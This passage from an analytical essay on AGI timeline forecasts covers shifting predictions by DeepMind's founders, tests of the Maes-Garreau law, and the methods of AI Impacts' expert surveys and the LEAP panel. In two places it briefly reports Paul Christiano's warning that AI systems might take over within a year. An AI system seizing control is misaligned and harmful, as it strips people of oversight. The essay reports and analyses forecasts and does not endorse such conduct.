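| May 2026 | About 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 | Mint |

His October answer implies almost the same years as his answer from January 2025. In between, he moved the date several years later and then back. Google had a commercial interest in AGI throughout, so that interest can't by itself explain the reversal. He has consistently defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, although at Davos he also included physical skills, which may have made that answer more cautious. He said his forecast in May was shorter because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had made him more confident that the industry was on the right technical path.

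His political aims don't neatly match the dates he forecasts either. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body to review the most powerful models before release, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. In October, when his forecast was shortest, he argued against writing rules too early, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier forecasts. The magazine profile, for example, gives his estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years, which doesn't match what he said at Davos.

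Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, kept the same forecast for much longer. In late 2011 he wrote on his blog that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he repeated the figure in October 2023, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. Few governments were thinking about AGI in 2011, so he probably didn't choose the date to influence them, though he already had a company to promote.

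In December 2025 he again gave a 50 per cent chance by 2028, this time for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. In November 2026 he raised his estimate for 2028 to 65 per cent. Inc. Russia links the change to a run of scientific results produced with AI that month, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof had passed its main technical checks, but other results still awaited independent review.

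Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 in both 2011 and 2025. If he had originally spread that probability evenly over the years from 2012 to 2028, then by the end of 2025, with no AGI, the chance of its arriving in the last three years would have been about 15 per cent. To stay at 50 per cent, he must have become more optimistic about those years, adopted a less demanding definition of AGI, or expected from the start that it would come late in the period.

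The same person often forecasts a near date and calls for action. The blogger TheZvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. We can't tell from this whether his forecast led him to call for a pause or he shortened the forecast to support one, because someone who sincerely expected a takeover that soon would also call for a pause.

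### A speaker's motive and the truth

If a founder would promise AGI within three years whether or not he believed it, his promise is no reason to think AGI is nearer or further away than we already believed. Likewise, Marcus's appeal for subscribers is no reason to think AGI is near.

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so their beliefs may also be the reason they have a stake in it. Hassabis says that Legg predicted in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind, that AGI would take 20 years. Google bought the company in 2014, which gave both men more reason to say that AGI was coming, but Legg had already made his forecast.

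A lack of motive also doesn't make a forecast accurate. Rutherford wrongly ruled out atomic energy, though he had no obvious financial reason to do so.

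## Do people predict AGI just before their own death?

People who hope that AGI will save them from dying have a reason to forecast it within their own lifetime. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly (2007), an editor of the magazine *Wired*, proposed a general rule about such predictions. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date on which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. For someone who expects to live 30 more years, that date is 29 years away. His Maes-Garreau law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point". The law does not cover predictions by people who dread what they are predicting.

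Kelly named the law after Pattie Maes, an MIT Media Lab researcher, and Joel Garreau, a journalist. Garreau had suggested that once a technology seems achievable, people tend to expect it within their own lifetimes.

### A talk in Linz

Maes had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers, which is usually called uploading. They thought the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to do it, so they only had to survive until then. In 1993 she gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival in Linz, Austria. She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and found that each person's predicted date matched the year in which they would turn 70.

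This account comes from Rodney Brooks. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints a passage in which Brooks says that he attended the conference and that Maes was his former postdoctoral student. Kelly quotes the same story from Brooks's book *Flesh and Machines* and adds that Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

The festival's records are little help. According to Ars Electronica's *Genetic Art* (1993), immortality was among the topics of that year's symposia, but Maes's programme text, *Building Artificial Creatures* (1993), is about animated animals that respond to a person's gestures. Nobody can now check how many people she included or how closely the years had to match.

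Kelly therefore made his own list, with a researcher's help, of people who had predicted the singularity. Only half of them, rather than "most", expected it before they died, and that count assumes they would live to 100, which few people do.

Critics also complained that the list misstated people's views. It gave 2004 as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's date, although he had spread his probability over the whole of the 21st century and beyond. It gave 2070 for Marvin Minsky, although he had also said "5 to 500" years, and 2005 for the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose range was 2005 to 2020. Correcting Yudkowsky's date would not change Kelly's count, because Yudkowsky could expect to be alive in either year, but correcting Bostrom's might. The list also left out well-known people who expected superhuman AI long after their own deaths.

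### Within a life or at the end of it

Kelly's law requires only that predictions fall within the speaker's lifetime, whereas Maes found them clustered near its end. A 30-year-old's prediction that AGI will arrive in five years fits Kelly's law but not the pattern Maes found.

Many predictions would fit the law even if nobody feared death. Anyone under 60 who expects AGI in 20 years expects it before they turn 80. Kelly himself suggested that people struggle to imagine the world after they die, and so tend to describe futures in which they could take part.

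A cluster of predictions just before people's own expected deaths would be harder to explain away. But hope alone doesn't lead people to choose the last possible year, since a person who wants AGI to save their life should prefer an earlier date. Hope would produce a cluster mainly among people who honestly expect AGI after their death, if they move that estimate just early enough to be alive for it.

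Any test also has to assume an age at death. Maes used 70, and Kelly used 100 for his list. Elsewhere in the essay, Kelly assumed that baby boomers were born around 1950 and live about 80 years. Those figures put their Maes-Garreau Point at about 2029, but Kelly gave it as 2040, the average predicted date for the singularity.

### The predictions dataset

The best evidence comes from a dataset commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI.

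Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If someone gave a year with a 50 per cent probability, Armstrong used that year, and if they gave a range, he used the midpoint. For a survey of experts, he used the median answer. He did not adjust the dates of people who had forecast superintelligence or something short of human-level AI.

He had to judge how to read phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with a midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later review by a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be interpreted as dates 50 years apart, even though speakers probably mean much the same thing by them.

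Lifetime claims are especially awkward to code because the coder has to choose a date that the speaker gave no basis for. Suppose a 40-year-old who will live to 80 says AGI will arrive "in my lifetime". Using the midpoint of the speaker's remaining life puts the prediction 20 years before death, while treating the claim as a deadline puts it exactly at death, which looks like perfect support for Maes.

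### Counting the predictions

Kaj Sotala tested both hypotheses and posted his results in the comments on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012). He assumed that everyone would live to 80. To test for clustering, he subtracted each person's expected year of death from the year they predicted AI would arrive, so zero meant the two years were the same. The published paper repeated the clustering test on a larger sample.

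| Test | Predictions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within the speaker's life | 65 | 31 (48%) |
| Within the speaker's life, one prediction per person | 46 | 19 (41%) |
| Within five years of expected death, one prediction per person | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Within five years of expected death, published paper | 55 | 12 (22%) |

The first two rows test Kelly's law, and neither reaches one half. But Sotala's selection was biased against the law. When he didn't know someone's age, he could include their prediction only if its date was so late that they would obviously be dead by then. The assumed lifespan of 80 years is also too short for older speakers, since an American who is 70 now can expect to reach 86.

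The samples differ in size partly because the clustering test requires an actual birth year. The third row has nine fewer predictions than the second, and eight of those nine had dates after the speaker's expected death, as we'd expect if Sotala dropped the people of unknown age. Armstrong and Sotala don't explain why the paper has 55 predictions. They may have restored repeat predictions, since 65 minus nine or ten predictions of unknown age leaves 55 or 56. In that case, some people count more than once in the 22 per cent.

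Sotala posted all 37 differences, so anyone can redo his test with the ages that Maes and Kelly used. The figures are approximate because he treated the few people already over 80 as if they would die in the year they made their prediction.

| Assumed age at death | AI arrives by then | AI arrives within five years of then, either side |
|---|---|---|
| 70, as in Maes's talk | 11 of 37 (30%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
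| 80, as in Sotala's test | 18 of 37 (49%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| 100, as in Kelly's list | 27 of 37 (73%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

Kelly's law fails if people live to 70 and holds comfortably if they live to 100, so a count of this kind is of little use without a realistic age at death. The clustering result depends less on that age, since no more than a quarter of the predictions fall in the window whatever age we assume. Maes, by contrast, reported a match for everyone.

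Even so, eight predictions around the age of 70 is more than an even spread would give. All but four of the 37 differences lie within about a century, so if they were evenly spread, an 11-year window would contain three or four on average. Fear of death is one possible reason for the excess. Another is that many of the speakers were middle-aged and expected AI in about 20 years. A 50-year-old who makes that prediction will be 70 at the predicted date.

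### Whether older people give nearer dates

AI Impacts compared people's ages with how many years away they thought AI was. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20, so the correlation between age and predicted time would be -1. AI Impacts found a correlation of -0.017, which is practically zero.

It used an edited version of the dataset. The editors had removed survey results, duplicates and predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart, and added some missing predictions. The edited version has 65 predictions, but they are not the same 65 that Sotala used.

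With so few predictions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.26 to 0.23. If half of the forecasters named the year they turn 80 and the other half ignored their age, the correlation would be only about -0.17, assuming a standard deviation of 12 years for ages and 50 years for the second group's forecasts. AI Impacts could easily have missed a correlation that weak, but Sotala would have noticed the pattern, because half of his differences would have been close to zero.

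Caution might also hide the effect, because researchers who remember the collapse of the 1980s AI boom may be wary of naming early dates even if they hope to see AI before they die. Together, the two tests rule out anything like the pattern Maes described, at least for human-level AI, but not a slight tendency in that direction.

### Always 20 years away

The dataset better fits another old joke, that AI is always about 20 years away. In Armstrong's post, over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. In the paper, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

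The usual explanation is that predicting AI in 20 years helps a researcher's career. The researcher gets credit for working on something important, and will probably have retired by the time anyone can show that the forecast was wrong.

We could distinguish the Maes-Garreau law from a habit of always saying "20 years" by following the same people as they age. Someone with that habit will make their predicted date a year later every year, while someone who expects AI at the end of their life will keep roughly the same date. Shane Legg doesn't fit the 20-year pattern, because his median date was 2028 in both 2011 and 2025.

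Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range. Armstrong's coding may have contributed to the cluster, because his midpoint rule counts "within thirty years" as 15 years and "within fifty years" as 25. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and found a median of 30 years ahead.

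Armstrong thought it was a bad sign that recent predictions resembled failed ones, because well-informed forecasters would be very unlikely to produce the same spread of dates as earlier forecasters who were wrong. AI Impacts was less surprised that early and late predictions looked alike, because most of them came within 20 years of one another. The six earliest predictions it examined, all from before 1980, were unusually optimistic.

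### Fear of death and uploading

Forecasts of human-level AI may be a poor test of Maes's effect. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* argues that if wanting to avoid death biases people's forecasts, the bias should be strongest for technologies that could save them. Uploading could do so, and the singularity might, but a machine that only matches human abilities would not directly keep anyone alive.

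As expected, the pattern is strongest for uploading and weakest for human-level AI. Maes reported a perfect match for uploading, Kelly found that half of his singularity predictions came within a long lifetime, and the MIRI dataset shows little sign of clustering for human-level AI. But nobody can check Maes's figures, and Kelly's list has the errors described above, so only the result for human-level AI is reasonably solid.

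A 2011 survey of an online community with a strong interest in the singularity also provides some evidence against the argument. The median age was 25 and the median date for the singularity was 2080, when a 25-year-old respondent would be 94. These people had as much reason as anyone to hope for an earlier date, although some may have expected medicine to keep them alive until 2080.

AI Impacts' distinction also doesn't hold for everyone. Maes's colleagues expected superhuman AI to deliver uploading almost at once, so in forecasting AI they were also forecasting their own survival. A better test would be to ask the same people when they expect each technology. If AI Impacts is right, their dates for uploading should cluster near their deaths more than their dates for human-level AI do.

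Researchers could also check, as AI Impacts suggests, whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society expect it sooner than others do. Hope of being saved from death by AGI can't explain a forecast like Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems might take over within a year.

AI Impacts goes a little too far in treating the failure of the law as evidence that wishful thinking has no strong effect on AI forecasts in general. Hopeful people of every age might name dates that are too early, and neither the clustering test nor the correlation with age would reveal it.

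### What a new test would need

A test on statements made since 2022 would need each speaker's date of birth, their definition of AGI and, ideally, their probabilities for several dates. It should take life expectancy from a life table rather than assume everyone dies at 80. It should also leave out claims about the speaker's lifetime that give no date, because the researcher would have to invent one. Brooks's "not in my lifetime" could be included because he set its cutoff at the end of 2049.

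Some predictions will fall near the speaker's death by chance. To estimate how many, a researcher could pair the forecasts with the speakers' ages at random, thousands of times, and count how often the predicted date falls near the speaker's death. If the rate expected by chance is 20 per cent, a sample of about 36 people would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 40 per cent. Detecting a true rate of 30 per cent would take about 140 people. A survey sample would be better than a collection of public forecasts, because people who volunteer forecasts in public tend to give earlier dates.

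Recent forecasts may also be too short-term to test this. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts from that year, includes one that gave about a 75 per cent chance to a set of advances before 1 February 2026. Unlike most older predictions, it has a clear deadline and a probability, but hardly anyone expects to die within six months. Forecasts of AGI in two to five years have the same problem, because they fall within almost every forecaster's lifetime but near the end of it only for the very old. The test would need many elderly forecasters, or many younger ones who still think AGI is decades away.

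Nobody seems to have published such a test of public statements. The closest is an analysis of an anonymous 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents were not asked their ages, but they reported how long they had worked in their main area of research. Experience had almost no relation to when they expected human-level AI. If anything, more experienced researchers gave slightly later dates. If researchers tended to place AI at the end of their own lives, the more experienced ones should have expected it sooner.

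## What aggregated expert forecasts say and how they are made

That 2022 survey is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run since 2016. Most readers see only a single year from the series, such as 2047, the year by which respondents to the 2023 round, in aggregate, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task. A newer round has since replaced that figure, but the 2023 round is still the best one for seeing how survey answers are turned into a date, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains the method in detail and AI Impacts later published an independent reanalysis of the answers.

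### From a questionnaire to a year

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than everyone else, so a survey with more of them would produce an earlier date.

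The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. It also told them to consider what is feasible rather than what companies would adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

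Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a single date. Half said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Three points don't give a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. For example, a person who gave the median answer to each question would say 5 years for a 10 per cent chance, 20 years for 50 per cent and 50 years for 90 per cent. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 reaches those probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years. The curve can also be used to estimate probabilities for other years, such as a 24 per cent chance of HLMI within ten years.

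The fit is often worse than that, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points but usually not three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the reanalysis that AI Impacts published, gives the example of a respondent who thought an event 90 per cent likely within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. But the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points.

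The last step is to combine the curves. For each calendar year, Grace and colleagues read each person's probability off their curve and averaged the probabilities. If they had averaged the years people gave, a few enormous answers would have dominated the result. The average answer for a 90 per cent chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. The average probability reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047. According to Adamczewski, it doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2110.

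The researchers disagreed more than a single year can show. Among those who estimated when HLMI would be 50 per cent likely, 15 per cent said in seven years or less and another 15 per cent said in 50 years or more. Few of them seem to have realised how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked a subset of respondents how far their view of the date differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10 per cent said "a lot".

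### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two halves of the sample gave very different forecasts of the same event. In the table below, the figures of 24 and 81 per cent come from the gamma curve described above, and the others are median answers.

| Time after the survey | Chance of HLMI, from people who gave years | Chance of HLMI, from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
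| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to give either years or probabilities, so the two groups should have had similar views on average. But when Grace and colleagues combined each group's curves separately, the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance after 17 years for the group that gave years and after 34 for the group that gave probabilities. If AI Impacts had used only one format, its headline date would have been about 2040 with years or about 2057 with probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight.

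Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had shown the same effect, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate. One possible explanation is that people asked when HLMI will be 90 per cent likely must name a year, even if they doubt it will ever be that likely. If they are asked instead for the probability 40 years ahead, they can say 50 per cent without naming such a year.

The format matters less for comparing rounds, because AI Impacts has used both formats each time. Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later dates expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 sample. Researchers therefore came to expect faster progress in the year after ChatGPT came out, although nobody can say exactly which date they had in mind.

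### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance of FAOL by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI.

The gap makes little sense if we take the definitions literally. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see which occupation would be left. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether the researchers really expect to have AI better than people at everything and then make little use of it for several generations. During that time, the machines would also be doing AI research better than people.

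Grace and colleagues also found the gap surprising and suggest several possible reasons for it. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, so some people who answered the other question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Some may have thought of occupations as involving physical work and tasks as mostly mental. Others may have forecast when employers would actually replace their workers, despite instructions not to.

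The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common type of occupation named, with 91 mentions, was computer and mathematical work, which is close to what the respondents do. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may give the date for that job, while someone who reads "every task" may picture one very capable machine.

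Answers to some questions depend less on wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. Researchers may have a more settled view of that risk than of when machines will outdo them at everything.

Their answers about specific tasks were also steadier. For 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. If the researchers had based their HLMI dates on the tasks that machines still had to master, we would expect the two sets of forecasts to have moved by more similar amounts. Many of them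 seem to have answered the general questions from an overall impression of how fast the field was moving, and that impression could easily have changed in 2023.

### Combining the two questions

Writers who quote the survey usually give the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cited the survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

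He therefore recommends combining the answers to both questions, with equal weight, into one forecast of when machines could do all tasks or occupations. He also uses the median probability for each year instead of the average. The resulting forecast gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. The 50 per cent date is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 date from the same survey. Most of the difference comes from combining the questions, because his other changes barely affect the 50 per cent date for either question on its own.

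A critic could object that if respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as different events, the combined date of 2073 is no better as a forecast of either. Adamczewski answers that Grace and colleagues already combine two formats that give dates 17 years apart, so they can't object in principle to combining questions that people answer differently. He is only moderately confident that combining HLMI and FAOL is an improvement, and he has very little confidence that the median is better than the average.

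His advice on presentation is easier to accept. He would quote two points on the curve, such as 20 per cent by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103, rather than a single year, and show how widely people disagreed. The middle half of respondents put the probability of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent. AI Impacts' original chart shows a narrow band around the average, but the band only indicates how precisely the survey measured that average. It shrinks as the sample grows, even if the researchers disagree just as much.

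### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts published the results of the next round in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers had answered in December 2024, according to the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
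|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 the forecast date for HLMI was 2061, or 45 years away. That date barely moved over the next six years, but by the end of 2024 HLMI was forecast to be 18 years away. The gap between the two questions has nearly halved since 2022, to 56 years, which is still far too long for two descriptions of almost the same event.

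AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. With so few replies, the date could be misleading if the people who answered differ from those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Portfolio reports that the survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Their staff see new models first and many expect AGI soon, so including too few of them may make the date too late.

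The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. A researcher who answered in December 2024 had not seen GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang to talk of AGI as already here.

More recent polls are much weaker. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years.

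Two years of progress can't explain all of the difference between that answer and 2042. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. The sample is also tiny. Of the respondents, 52.4 per cent thought that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent must have thought both that AGI needed one and that it would arrive within five years or was already here. Those two views are consistent if the breakthrough is close, but the forecast then depends on something that Stuart Russell considered impossible to schedule.

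### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which supplied the timeline for the earlier survival calculation, surveys the same people repeatedly. This makes it easier to tell whether forecasts change because people change their minds or because different people answer. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also completed the first wave in the summer of 2025.

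LEAP's median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, even though they exclude the 20 per cent chance that most of the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP's definition is also easier to meet in most ways, which would suggest an earlier date. It leaves out physical work and lets the system cost more than a human worker, while the survey's HLMI must do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than a human. LEAP does require a commercial product, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible, but this probably doesn't explain all of the eight-year gap between 2042 and 2050, because companies rarely take that long to sell such a valuable technology. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the question was asked.

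The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the results gives two different definitions of AGI. The main text sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote sets a much higher one, describing AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

No accepted test for AGI exists, so the question is about the panel's future opinion. A vote lets the Institute settle the forecast and score the people who made it, but it also requires panelists to predict how their colleagues will vote. Someone who thinks AGI will exist by 2032 should give a later date if they expect the others to keep disagreeing about it, or an earlier one if they think the others are easily impressed.

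Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, relies on fixed tests instead. Its question about a "weakly general" AI system requires one system to pass a Turing test, answer tricky questions about the meaning of sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its question about the first "general" AI system requires the system to pass a longer, harder Turing test and exams in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. Fixed tests leave less room for argument, but they make the date depend on whichever test AI passes last. If robots are slow to learn to assemble model cars, the second question will stay open even if AI does office work well.

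### How the Institute misreported a forecast

In LEAP's first report, the Institute mistakenly presented a forecast of how panelists would vote as a probability. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that date as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the Institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

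Panelists who forecast the same vote share can disagree about how likely rapid progress is, so a forecast vote share is not a probability. One panelist might be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and that nearly everyone else will choose "moderate". Another might think there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77 per cent chance that nobody does. Both could answer 23 per cent, but only the second thinks that most of the panel might call progress rapid.

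After a critic raised the problem, the Institute corrected its report in December 2025, along with *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel. The report now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The blogger titotal, who seems to have helped persuade the Institute, published a full explanation of the error.

The critic also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and panelists had no way to say that they expected less. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. That is a fair reading of the question, but it means that a vote for "slow" is weak evidence of how much progress the voter expects. Readers could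 also easily think that experts regard the slow scenario as a minimum.

The AGI question in the eighth wave asks for the probability of one event, that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer of 80 per cent is therefore a probability, and the first problem doesn't apply.

### How the forecasts have fared

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record in forecasting AGI, which makes it hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. The closest substitute is their record on smaller questions about AI that already have answers.

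LEAP's eighth wave included one such question. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. The median forecasts of this figure for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and about 18 minutes below the experts'.

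The panel's longer forecasts look even more cautious. The experts' forecast for 2026, growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, would double the figure about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in about September 2027. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which implies that after 2026 the figure would double only about every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters gave 2028, and the public gave 2037. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power, and the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

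In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 27 years, or by 2050. In 2025 the most doubtful quarter of LEAP experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 30 per cent or less, while the most confident quarter put it at 81 per cent or more. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems. If the proof produced with AI in November 2026 holds up, and if AI did enough of the work to count, it arrived three years after the survey and 24 years before its median date. That is very early, but one early result doesn't prove the forecast unreasonable, because a median leaves half of the probability for earlier years.

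Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and likewise found that the public, superforecasters and AI experts had all underestimated it. His own numbers were also too low. In March 2025 he had projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and progress exceeded that too.

These misses are weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. They all come from the same few years, so one unexpectedly fast stretch of progress could account for most of them. In the 1960s, experts made the opposite mistake and were too optimistic. Tests of software and mathematics also measure what AI does best, while AGI on LEAP's definition has to manage every non-physical occupation. A forecaster can therefore be too pessimistic about these tests and still be right about AGI.

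Even so, people who base their AGI date on how fast they expect AI to improve have a reason to move it closer if they have just underestimated that speed. The LEAP panelists have begun to revise their views in this direction. The Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated progress the most in Todd's comparison, raised their average about twice as much as the experts did.

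The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. If that year ends without HLMI, that would not show the forecast was wrong, because it gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance.

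## How public statements differ from aggregated forecasts

In spring 2026, the median forecast for AGI among the experts on LEAP was 2050, while several heads of AI laboratories predicted dates before 2030. For decades, people who volunteered a forecast in public have tended to give earlier dates than similar people who answered a survey.

### A gap of about a decade

AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public predictions from the MIRI dataset made by similar kinds of people. In three comparisons, the survey's median date was later than the public predictions, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the public predictions. AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later, though its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the difference at less than a decade.

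The comparison is rough, because some groups contain only a few people, but it may understate the gap. The date predicted in a public statement can depend on the question. If an interviewer asks whether AI will arrive by 2060, a person who expects it by 2030 will say yes, and the dataset will contain a prediction for 2060. Surveys often ask for the median date, which avoids this problem.

Public forecasts can be biased toward early dates even if everyone is honest. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers may also prefer the book that predicts it sooner. People who collect predictions can add to the bias. When Ray Kurzweil bet against Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, one dataset counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. Survey respondents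 usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and they answer anonymously, so having an unusual opinion has less influence on whether they give a forecast.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, mostly because of public statements by people such as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. AI Impacts' edited dataset has six statements from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median for the whole dataset is 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been 1 in 64.

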